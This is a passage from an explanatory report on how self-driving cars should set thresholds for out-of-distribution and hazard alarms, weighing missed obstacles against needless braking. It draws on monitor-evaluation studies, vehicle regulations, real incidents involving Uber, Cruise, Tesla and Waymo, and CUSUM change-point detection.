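π × (1 − TPR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both the TPR and the FPR. The change is worth making as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it adds:

π × C_miss × (rise in TPR) > (1 − π) × C_false × (rise in FPR)

The two sides are equal at the best threshold, so the slope of the curve there (the rise in TPR divided by the rise in FPR) equals the bar. The slope at any threshold is also the likelihood ratio of a frame with exactly that score, so the two versions of the rule agree if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios.

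### Speed, traffic and the fallback

The invented detector with bell curves centred on 0 and 2 shows how far the best threshold can move. Its likelihood ratio at score s is exp(2s − 2). The penalties below are also invented, and are scaled so that easing off needlessly for one frame counts as 1.

| Situation and fallback | OOD frames | C_false | C_miss | Bar | OOD frames caught | Ordinary frames flagged |
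|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, easing off | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| Motorway, hard braking | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.05% |
| Car park, stopping | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| Motorway after a storm, easing off | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 98% | 56% |

Low speed makes both errors much less serious, so the car park has the same alarm threshold as the first row. After the storm, the car should slow down even for many frames that look typical of ordinary driving, so in practice it would simply drive more slowly.

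Using the wrong threshold can be worse than having no detector. With no detector, misses on the motorway cause 10,000 units of harm per 100,000 frames. A detector that makes the car ease off, with the best threshold for that response, reduces the total harm from misses and false alarms to about 7,200. If engineers change the response to hard braking but keep the same threshold, the total rises to about 21,300. The best threshold for hard braking lowers it to about 9,500, which is slightly better than having no detector.

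A false alarm that would hurt nobody on an empty road might do much more harm in traffic if the car brakes hard. Suppose a driver is following one second behind at 110 km/h, a gap of about 31 metres, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the driver behind has to brake at about 4.6 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs almost 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage.

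A car could in principle recalculate the bar as it drives, since it knows its speed and can usually measure the gap to the vehicle behind. The left side of the rule is harder to calculate because p(s | OOD) describes how unknown objects will score, which engineers have to estimate from imperfect stand-ins. The table also assigns costs to each frame separately, although alarms and obstacles both last for consecutive frames. A more careful calculation would use the base rate and costs of whole encounters.

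### Measuring whether a monitor makes the car safer

Three measures extend this accounting to the whole car. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define them using two "returns". The safety return, R_S, adds up how safely things go after the model's output on an input x, and the mission return, R_M, adds up how much progress the vehicle makes. Write f for the model alone, (f, m) for the model with its monitor, and f* for a model that is always right. Then, averaging over all the inputs,

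- **Safety gain** = average of R_S(f, m) − R_S(f), the harm that the monitor removes.
- **Residual hazard** = average of R_S(f*) − R_S(f, m), the harm that remains.
- **Availability cost** = average of R_M(f) − R_M(f, m), the progress that the monitor costs.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to R_S(f*) − R_S(f), the hazard of the car without a monitor.

Suppose the model makes a dangerous error on 10 of 1,000 frames. A monitor catches six of those errors and also flags 50 of the other 990 frames. The safety return is 0 when a frame leads to harm and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 for a needless alarm and 1 otherwise. If every alarm ends safely, the safety gain is 6/1,000. The other rows show what happens if some of the 50 false alarms cause harm.

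| False alarms that cause harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| 8 | −0.002 | 0.012 | 0.050 |

The monitor's TPR and FPR are the same in all three rows, but in the last row it makes the car more dangerous.

Guerin and colleagues tried the measures in a driving simulator, where the car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if contrast fell too low or if detected objects appeared and vanished implausibly.

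| What the returns measured | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor did well at catching the pedestrian detector's errors, flagging about three quarters of them with few false alarms. But it prevented only half of the accidents (about four of eight, inferring from the figures) and cut the car's driving time by 80%. The loss was so large partly because any alarm ended the run, so a false alarm near the start eliminated all the driving that would have followed. A real car might have driven on after a few seconds. The test also favored the monitor, because the simulated car stopped instantly and only collisions with the pedestrian counted as harm, so a needless stop could never cause a crash.

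In their drone experiment, false alarms could cause harm. A drone that has lost its position picks a landing zone from a camera image, and a monitor checks each candidate zone at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers scored it on recognising unsafe zones, but only 0.108 when they scored it on where the drone would land, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left the drone with no better option. A car could make the same mistake by rejecting an unfamiliar-looking lay-by and stopping in its lane.

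### A driving study that used the measures

Salvi and colleagues applied these measures to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on photographs from BDD100K. They built a "fuzzy" monitor, which learns readable rules linking weather, time of day and image quality to the detector's failures. They used the rules to exclude conditions where the detector was unreliable, then tested monitors on the remaining images. One test counted only hazardous errors, meaning missed cars in the area directly ahead. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

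| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazardous errors caught | Other images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0% | 3% |

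The fuzzy monitor's safety gain on hazardous errors was zero, although the paper's abstract reports that it increased safety more than its rivals did. Its availability cost was low because it rarely raised an alarm. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the exclusions, which had left little hazard to remove. That is partly fair, since only about half a percent of the images contained a hazardous error. Yet the neural network caught most of the errors that remained, though it also flagged three quarters of the other images.

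None of the monitors did much better than guessing. The neural network was only about 1.1 times as likely to raise an alarm on a hazardous image as on any other (85% against 77%), so an alarm barely changes the odds that something is wrong. The sample also had only about a dozen hazardous images. If all the monitors faced the same images, safety gain plus residual hazard should be the same in every row, but the sum ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Salvi and colleagues probably didn't test every monitor on the same set, so small differences between rows mean little.

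### When in doubt, stop?

Many people would want a self-driving car to stop when it can't identify an object. This seems reasonable, because the worst outcome of a miss is a death, whereas most needless stops cause only delay. Halving a car's speed cuts the energy of an impact by three quarters, and a stationary car can't run anyone over. Stopping also gives the car time to collect more images, or a remote helper time to look at them.

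Ferreira and colleagues accept emergency braking as a common default but warn that it might not be safe on a highway. They also warn that the other usual default, handing control back to a human driver, can be dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction. In their view, few studies of monitors consider what the car should do after an alarm. A car stopped in a fast lane is itself an unexpected obstacle. It can also block an ambulance or strand its passengers beside moving traffic. These harms fall largely on people outside the car, who had no say in how cautious it should be.

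The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because each is right about different roads. Stopping is a good response to doubt where traffic is slow and other drivers expect vehicles to stop. EU rules for cars that park themselves come close to relying on this. They cap the speed at 30 km/h, from which a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about nine metres, and require the car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. That requirement would be much harder to meet on a motorway. The system must also avoid any negative effect on safety or traffic flow, so constant needless stops are unacceptable even in car parks.

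On fast roads, a policy of "when in doubt, stop" works only if the car requires strong evidence before acting or responds with something gentler than braking in its lane. This is consistent with the threshold rule, which requires stronger evidence when the fallback is more dangerous.

### What the rules require

Regulators call the standard fallback a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, this manoeuvre aims to minimise risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. This leaves the vehicle in a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

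The regulation requires this manoeuvre at the edge of the ODD and when a failure prevents the car from driving. After an accident, the car must aim to perform one, and passengers must be able to request one at any time. The car should stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and road layout, and signal its intention, for example with hazard lights. It may exceed the usual braking limit only if it has a severe failure.

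An unfamiliar object inside the ODD is not on that list. The car still has to handle it, but the manufacturer decides whether an OOD alarm should lead to a stop. But if a manufacturer used an OOD detector to recognise the edge of the ODD, every alarm could trigger a compulsory stop. Only the rules for self-parking cars explicitly make an exception for a car that merely appeared to leave its ODD.

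Restarting can also be difficult. The car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. If an odd patch of tarmac caused the alarm, a car stopped in front of it will probably keep getting the same high score until a person intervenes. A false alarm from a single frame could then block a lane for many minutes.

In January 2020, the British Standards Institution (BSI) defined the minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June, according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the definition had become a stable, stopped condition that a driver or system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. This weaker definition might include a car stopped in a live lane, which the older one would hardly have included.

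A United Nations regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months, according to a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and report on performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

The UN requirements set out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it should get there or where it should end up, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The car could stop in the lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking space. These options have very different consequences, so two cars with the same detector could both comply and still need very different thresholds.

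Industry standards also do not set the threshold. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies minimal-risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. It includes tests for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, but does not cover the detection methods that trigger the manoeuvres.

### Can anyone put numbers on these costs?

One objection to the rule is that nobody knows how much harm a miss or a false alarm would cause. The harm from a miss depends on objects that nobody has seen, and the harm from a false alarm depends on how the drivers behind the car react. Comparing a rare death with thousands of small delays also involves a moral judgement, which engineers have no special authority to make.

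Worst-case assumptions can overstate the danger too much to help a manufacturer choose a threshold. In a safety argument for their example, Salvi and colleagues conservatively count every missed stationary car as a crash and assume that the self-driving car meets a stationary one every 500 metres. Their upper limit is 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second. Their own description of the tracking software shows how far this figure overstates the danger.

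Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody writes it down. Switching the detector off implies that no alarm it could raise is worth the risk of a false one. When the invented detector flags 0.1% of ordinary frames, its threshold is at a likelihood ratio of about 65. If one frame in 100,000 is OOD, that threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Catching 95% of OOD frames, the setting at which FPR95 is measured, would be right only if a miss were about 360,000 times as bad.

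That reply is correct, but working out the implied ratio requires the base rate and the scores of unknown objects, and both are guesses. If engineers can say only that a miss is between 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar in the motorway example could be anywhere from 100 down to 1, and the invented detector would catch anywhere from 10% to 84% of OOD frames. That range is too wide to settle the threshold, but it does rule out some choices, and stating it lets other people see and dispute the assumptions.

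EU law defines a self-driving car's risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Harm from needless braking therefore counts toward the same total as harm from missed obstacles. Manufacturers must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, using accident data where available. They may not place the lives of people inside the car above those of people outside it, so a motorcyclist following the car must count as much as a passenger.

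Better data on stops would narrow the range, but reporting rules may not produce it. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment from the engineering standards body on the draft UN text, pointed out two gaps in the rules for reporting failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. Manufacturers would not have to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place, a term the text doesn't define, or one that came into conflict with other traffic while stopping.

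## What have real incidents shown?

Regulators and companies have published accounts of incidents in which an automated car reacted too late, too weakly, in the wrong way, or when there was no hazard. None of the accounts below mentions an OOD detector, but several involve hazard alarms, labels for unknown objects and requests for help, which can fail in similar ways. Those accounts also record what the car did next.

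### A pedestrian with changing labels

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

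| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Will stay still |
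| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Still, but partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the car sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually |

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software also discarded the record of its past movement. As a woman walked steadily across the road, the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time her label changed, it treated her as a new object that was standing still.

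Uber's software labeled the pedestrian "other" more than five seconds before the crash. The label worked as a crude detector of unknown objects, but the planner then treated her as harmless. A better detector would not have helped unless Uber had also changed how the planner responded to unknown objects.

The hazard alarm was correct but late. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would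 sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

The delay may have mattered less than those limits. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once but increased the force only as fast as Uber allowed, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the first instant would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h.

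Earlier caution would have made a much bigger difference. At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 metres away, and gentle braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about 50 metres. An alarm based on the changing labels could have started that braking. The monitor that Guerin and colleagues tested in their simulator used a similar sign, checking for objects that appeared and vanished implausibly. But the NTSB's timeline covers only one object on one trip. If the labels for bushes and parked cars also kept changing, the same alarm would often have stopped Uber's cars in Tempe unnecessarily.

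The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, which removed a second hazard alarm that might have caught what the first missed. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available again, kept an object's movement history when its label changed, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

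### A car that pulled over after a crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car's fallback, pulling over after a crash, harmed a pedestrian. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the car, which was run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and drove about six metres with her trapped underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

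California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise no longer has permission to deploy its cars or to test them without a driver.

The car correctly detected a collision, so this was not a false alarm, but it misidentified the type. It then carried out a manoeuvre that is usually sensible, when the safest option was to stay where it was. Leaving the traffic lane normally protects the passengers and the drivers behind, and under the EU regulation, cars must aim for a minimal-risk manoeuvre after an accident.

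Few driving datasets probably include a person under the car, so an OOD detector might well have flagged the scene. A correct alarm would have prevented the dragging if the car's fallback was to stay still, but would have led to the same injuries if the fallback was to pull over.

### Needless braking in Teslas

Tesla drivers have reported a much more common and much less harmful error, known as "phantom braking", in which their cars slowed suddenly for no visible reason while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in February 2022 covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and closed it on 29 June 2026.

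The closing document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 1,182 reports to the regulator and 25,731 to Tesla, for a total of 25,900 after duplicates are removed. None involved a crash or an injury. In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in its lane. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the car did not stop completely or leave its lane.

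The gap between the cars helps explain why nobody crashed. If the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by that delay. A loss of 32 km/h uses up about 13 metres, and a driver following one second behind at 110 km/h has about 31 metres. If the car in front braked to a stop, the same driver would need about 46 metres. The complaints are good evidence that brief, partial braking is seldom dangerous, but they don't show that a needless full stop would be safe. A driverless car also has nobody on board to override the braking by pressing the accelerator.

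NHTSA didn't establish what made the cars brake, and its account contains no evidence of an OOD alarm. The braking was also separate from automatic emergency braking, which has its own warnings. It most resembled a false hazard response, in which the car slowed as if something were in the way. Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. If shadows were the trigger, the inputs were probably familiar, since sunny roads with shadows are common in almost any driving dataset. NHTSA also noted that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's change in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone.

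Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that changed how the system handled unexpected slowing. NHTSA's count of incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. The updates may explain much of the drop, but complaints had also risen around the time of a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press reports about it. Some of the later fall could be because people lost interest in reporting. The document closing the investigation gives no figures on whether cars that braked less often for nothing also became slower to brake for real hazards, which an engineer choosing a threshold would need to know.

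NHTSA closed the case because the cars had stayed in their lanes, the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision, and the danger to drivers appeared small. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

A car's request for help can also be an alarm, and if many cars stop to wait for help at once, they can block a street. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation piled up. Some cars waited so long that they added to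 the congestion, and Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

The company had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. It said it would refine the checks for a larger fleet and give the cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

The designers had plainly foreseen dark signals, and the cars usually handled them. No OOD or hazard alarm seems to have been involved. If a car had already chosen correctly, its request was similar to a false alarm, because it gained nothing by waiting for an answer. On a normal day, one such request delays the car by a few seconds. During the power cut, hundreds of cars faced the same unusual condition at once, so each new request made the others wait longer. C_false, the penalty for a false alarm in the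 threshold rule, therefore depends on how many other cars are raising one at the same time.

Shortly after the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have interrupted wireless communication, the cars might have rejected the remote workers' recommendations, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo later reported a backlog, which fits the third explanation best, but it didn't say whether the cause was the sorting or a shortage of workers.

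Smith also objects to how the industry classifies such cars. A car at level 4 of the standard scale has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If a robotaxi pauses in a live lane to wait for an answer, in a way a human driver wouldn't, Smith says level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. For four years, Smith has pressed for a minimum standard in the definition of "minimal risk condition", so that a car wouldn't qualify just by being stationary. Photographs of the outage show some robotaxis blocking others, which couldn't have moved even if they had received an answer.

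### Flood water

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because they could respond too weakly to a hazard they had detected. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a car might slow but not stop after detecting such water.

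Slowing down is a reasonable response to a doubtful alarm on a fast road, but it isn't enough when the alarm is right and the road ahead is impassable. Engineers could have the car slow down when the score passes one threshold and stop when it passes a higher one, but to set the higher threshold they would still have to weigh needless stops against the risk of driving into floodwater.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. It did not change the detector or the response. Under the definition based on the design domain, the remedy made a flood-prone road in heavy rain OOD, even though the cars' models had not changed.

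### Closed freeway lanes

In the invented example of the German car, widely spaced cones closed a lane and the planner steered between two of them. Seven Waymo cars did something very similar near San Francisco on 18 May 2026, entering closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. In April, six other Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for the June recall of 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible causes. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a miss. In the second case, a car that entered a closed lane to avoid another hazard may have raised a correct alarm about that hazard but compared the two dangers badly. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo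 Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, none of the 13 entries led to a collision or an injury.

The new software recognized construction zones better and gave them higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, again with no collisions or injuries. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, points out that the last three came after another software update.

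| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then installed new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Recalled 4,488 vehicles and removed freeway driving for the time being |

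The safety researcher Philip Koopman had already criticised Waymo in June, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, for repairs that didn't last. A new failure doesn't always mean that an earlier repair failed, because a car that misses a sign on a ramp may need a different repair from one that drives between cones, and each repair may have worked on the fault it was meant for. The incidents of 9 November are stronger evidence for his criticism, because cars again entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, months after an update meant to prevent this.

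Cones and roadworks are common, and Waymo must have recorded many of them, so a detector of unknown objects would probably have flagged little. A collision check also can't easily distinguish open road from a gap between cones that is wide enough for a car. Dangers in a closed lane, such as workers on foot and parked machinery, may be too far ahead to trigger a hazard alarm when the car turns in.

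### Police on the road

A car can also detect people correctly but misinterpret what they are doing. On 6 November, a Waymo car came up behind the California Highway Patrol during a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that someone can clear debris or an accident. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

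Hogan calls this a novel situation for the software, which is possible, though traffic breaks are routine in California. Every object in the scene was familiar, and there was free space beside the police cars, so an unknown-object alarm or a simple collision alarm would have been unlikely to go off. A monitor would have had to recognise the police cars' movements as an instruction.

In November, Waymo filed a separate recall, also for 4,488 vehicles, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. According to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, a car might obey an officer's signal to stop but then fail to stay stopped, and could enter the junction without permission. Only software from before 17 September 2026 had the fault, so Waymo had apparently corrected it two months before the recall. The cars recognised the signal at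 first, so a test on single frames could have counted the case as a success.

### California's freeway ban

From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing its autonomous vehicles on California freeways. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the company's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The agency pointed to three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November and to the traffic break the following day. It also said the restrictions and repairs after the May incidents had not prevented new ones.

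Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo's cars still drive on ordinary streets and that the company continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy.

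Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. If "reliably" means a 99% success rate, showing it would take 299 independent trials without a failure, as it would for a detector's hit rate, and each trial would need a different closure. No such sample exists for "other hazards", which could include almost anything.

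### Detections that nobody reports

Nobody files a report when a self-driving car recognises a row of cones and stays out of the closed lane, so regulators' records contain the misses but not the correct responses. Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. If they met 1,000 freeway closures in that time, they handled 98.9% of them correctly, and if they met 100,000, they handled 99.99%. The recalls don't show how many closures the cars met, and neither does Waymo's mileage, which the California State Assembly puts at 61.5 million miles from 2023 onwards.

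Incidents also tend to come in groups. The 13 entries from April and May cover only three dates, and several cars may have made the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 failures might involve as few as three distinct situations. Such groups are likely in a large fleet running identical software, because a scene that causes an error in one car can cause the same error in the next car a minute later.

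Needless stops are probably the most underreported error. A fatal crash brings in investigators who reconstruct events to a tenth of a second, as the NTSB did in Tempe. The Tesla complaints exist because each car had a driver who noticed the braking and was annoyed by it. People stuck behind a stopped robotaxi for half a minute seldom have a reason to write to a regulator, and they can't tell whether it stopped because of a false alarm, a real hazard or a slow answer from a remote worker. A comparison of false alarms and misses based only on published incidents would therefore make false alarms look rarer than they are.

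The public accounts also leave out the scores of any OOD detectors that the companies run. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether a detector flagged the cones on Route 101 and the alarm was overruled, or whether it gave them the same score as any other cones. The first problem would require changing how the car responds to alarms, and the second would require a different detector.

Overall crash rates avoid some of these problems because they include trips where nothing went wrong. Potter notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is evidence about the whole car on the roads where it has driven, and it includes crashes caused by both misses and needless braking. We can't infer much about the detector from it, because a company could reach the same figure with an excellent detector, or with a poor one and a planner that usually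 drives safely without its help.

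## Can the tradeoff be eased?

Moving a detector's threshold only trades misses against false alarms. Engineers can sometimes reduce both by having the car collect more evidence before it raises an alarm, and they can make either error less harmful by changing how the car responds. These improvements require more time, extra sensors or slower driving.

### Adding up evidence over time

A detector that judges each frame separately ignores what the previous frames showed. Change-point detection uses them to find the moment when scores start coming from a different distribution. A standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), works as follows:

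1. For each new frame, calculate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the score favours "OOD" and negative if it favours "ordinary".
2. Add the result to a running sum.
3. If the sum drops below zero, set it back to zero, so that an hour of ordinary driving can't delay a later alarm.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a limit b.

In symbols, the sum after frame t is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln [p(s_t | OOD) / p(s_t | ID)])

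For the invented detector with bell curves centred on 0 and 2, the logarithm is 2s − 2. A typical ordinary frame therefore subtracts 2 from the sum and a typical OOD frame adds 2. Here is how the sum might change, with a limit of 10.5, if a mattress comes into view at frame 4.

| Frame | Score s | Evidence (2s − 2) | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −2.6 | 0 |
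| 4 | 1.6 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | +3.4 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | +0.4 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 2.9 | +3.8 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 2.3 | +2.6 | 11.4 (alarm) |

If frames are independent, such a detector with a limit of b has a mean time to false alarm of at least e^b frames. A limit of 10.5 gives about 36,000 frames, or an hour at ten frames a second, and the average delay in detecting OOD inputs is about six frames. A detector that judges each frame separately would need a threshold of about 4.03 to average one false alarm an hour. Only 2% of OOD frames score that high, so its average delay would be 47 frames.

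At 43 mph (about 70 km/h), a car travels about 19 metres in one second, so it covers about 12 metres before the running sum raises an alarm and about 90 before the single-frame rule does. Making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising the running sum's limit by only 2.3, which delays the alarm by about one more frame.

Real frames are not independent, which removes much of the gain. Suppose each score persists for two seconds, or 20 frames, because the same shadow or patch of tarmac stays in view. About a tenth of ordinary scores are above roughly 1.26, and any of these would push the sum past the limit before the scene changes. The car would get roughly 190 false alarms an hour instead of one. Adding only one score every two seconds would restore the guarantee, but collecting six scores would then take 12 seconds, during which the car would travel about 230 metres.

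A running sum therefore works better for lasting changes, such as rain on a camera lens, than for an object the car will reach in three seconds. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish sporadic errors, which a robot may be able to tolerate, from the consistent errors that a change in conditions produces.

### A test on predicted paths

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) applies CUSUM to the prediction stage. Its monitor measures how far other road users end up from where the car predicted they would be. It works without access to the prediction model's internals and took 5.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 38.7 milliseconds for an ensemble.

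They used three traffic datasets: ApolloScape and nuScenes, as examples of busy urban junctions, and NGSIM, which covers highways. In all three, the errors fell into a low group and a high group, even in familiar traffic. The high group's share ranged from 6% to 42%, depending on the dataset and the prediction model. A single threshold would therefore be too sensitive at a crowded junction or too slow on an open highway. Their version first estimates which group the current error belongs to, then uses that group's normal errors and alarm limit.

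This raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.93 with one prediction model and from 0.89 to 0.95 with another. The area under the precision-recall curve roughly doubled in both cases, but only to 0.11 and 0.20.

CUSUM also needs p(s | OOD), the distribution of errors on out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody knows in advance. Guo and Su therefore tested CUSUM with three levels of knowledge about that distribution. The distances below assume ten time steps a second and a car moving at 43 mph.

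| What the monitor knows about OOD errors | Average delay | Distance travelled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their full distribution | 8.2 steps | 16 m | 0.95 |
| Only their average and spread | 9.1 steps | 17 m | 0.93 |
| Nothing, so it assumes a fixed increase | 12.4 steps | 24 m | 0.895 |

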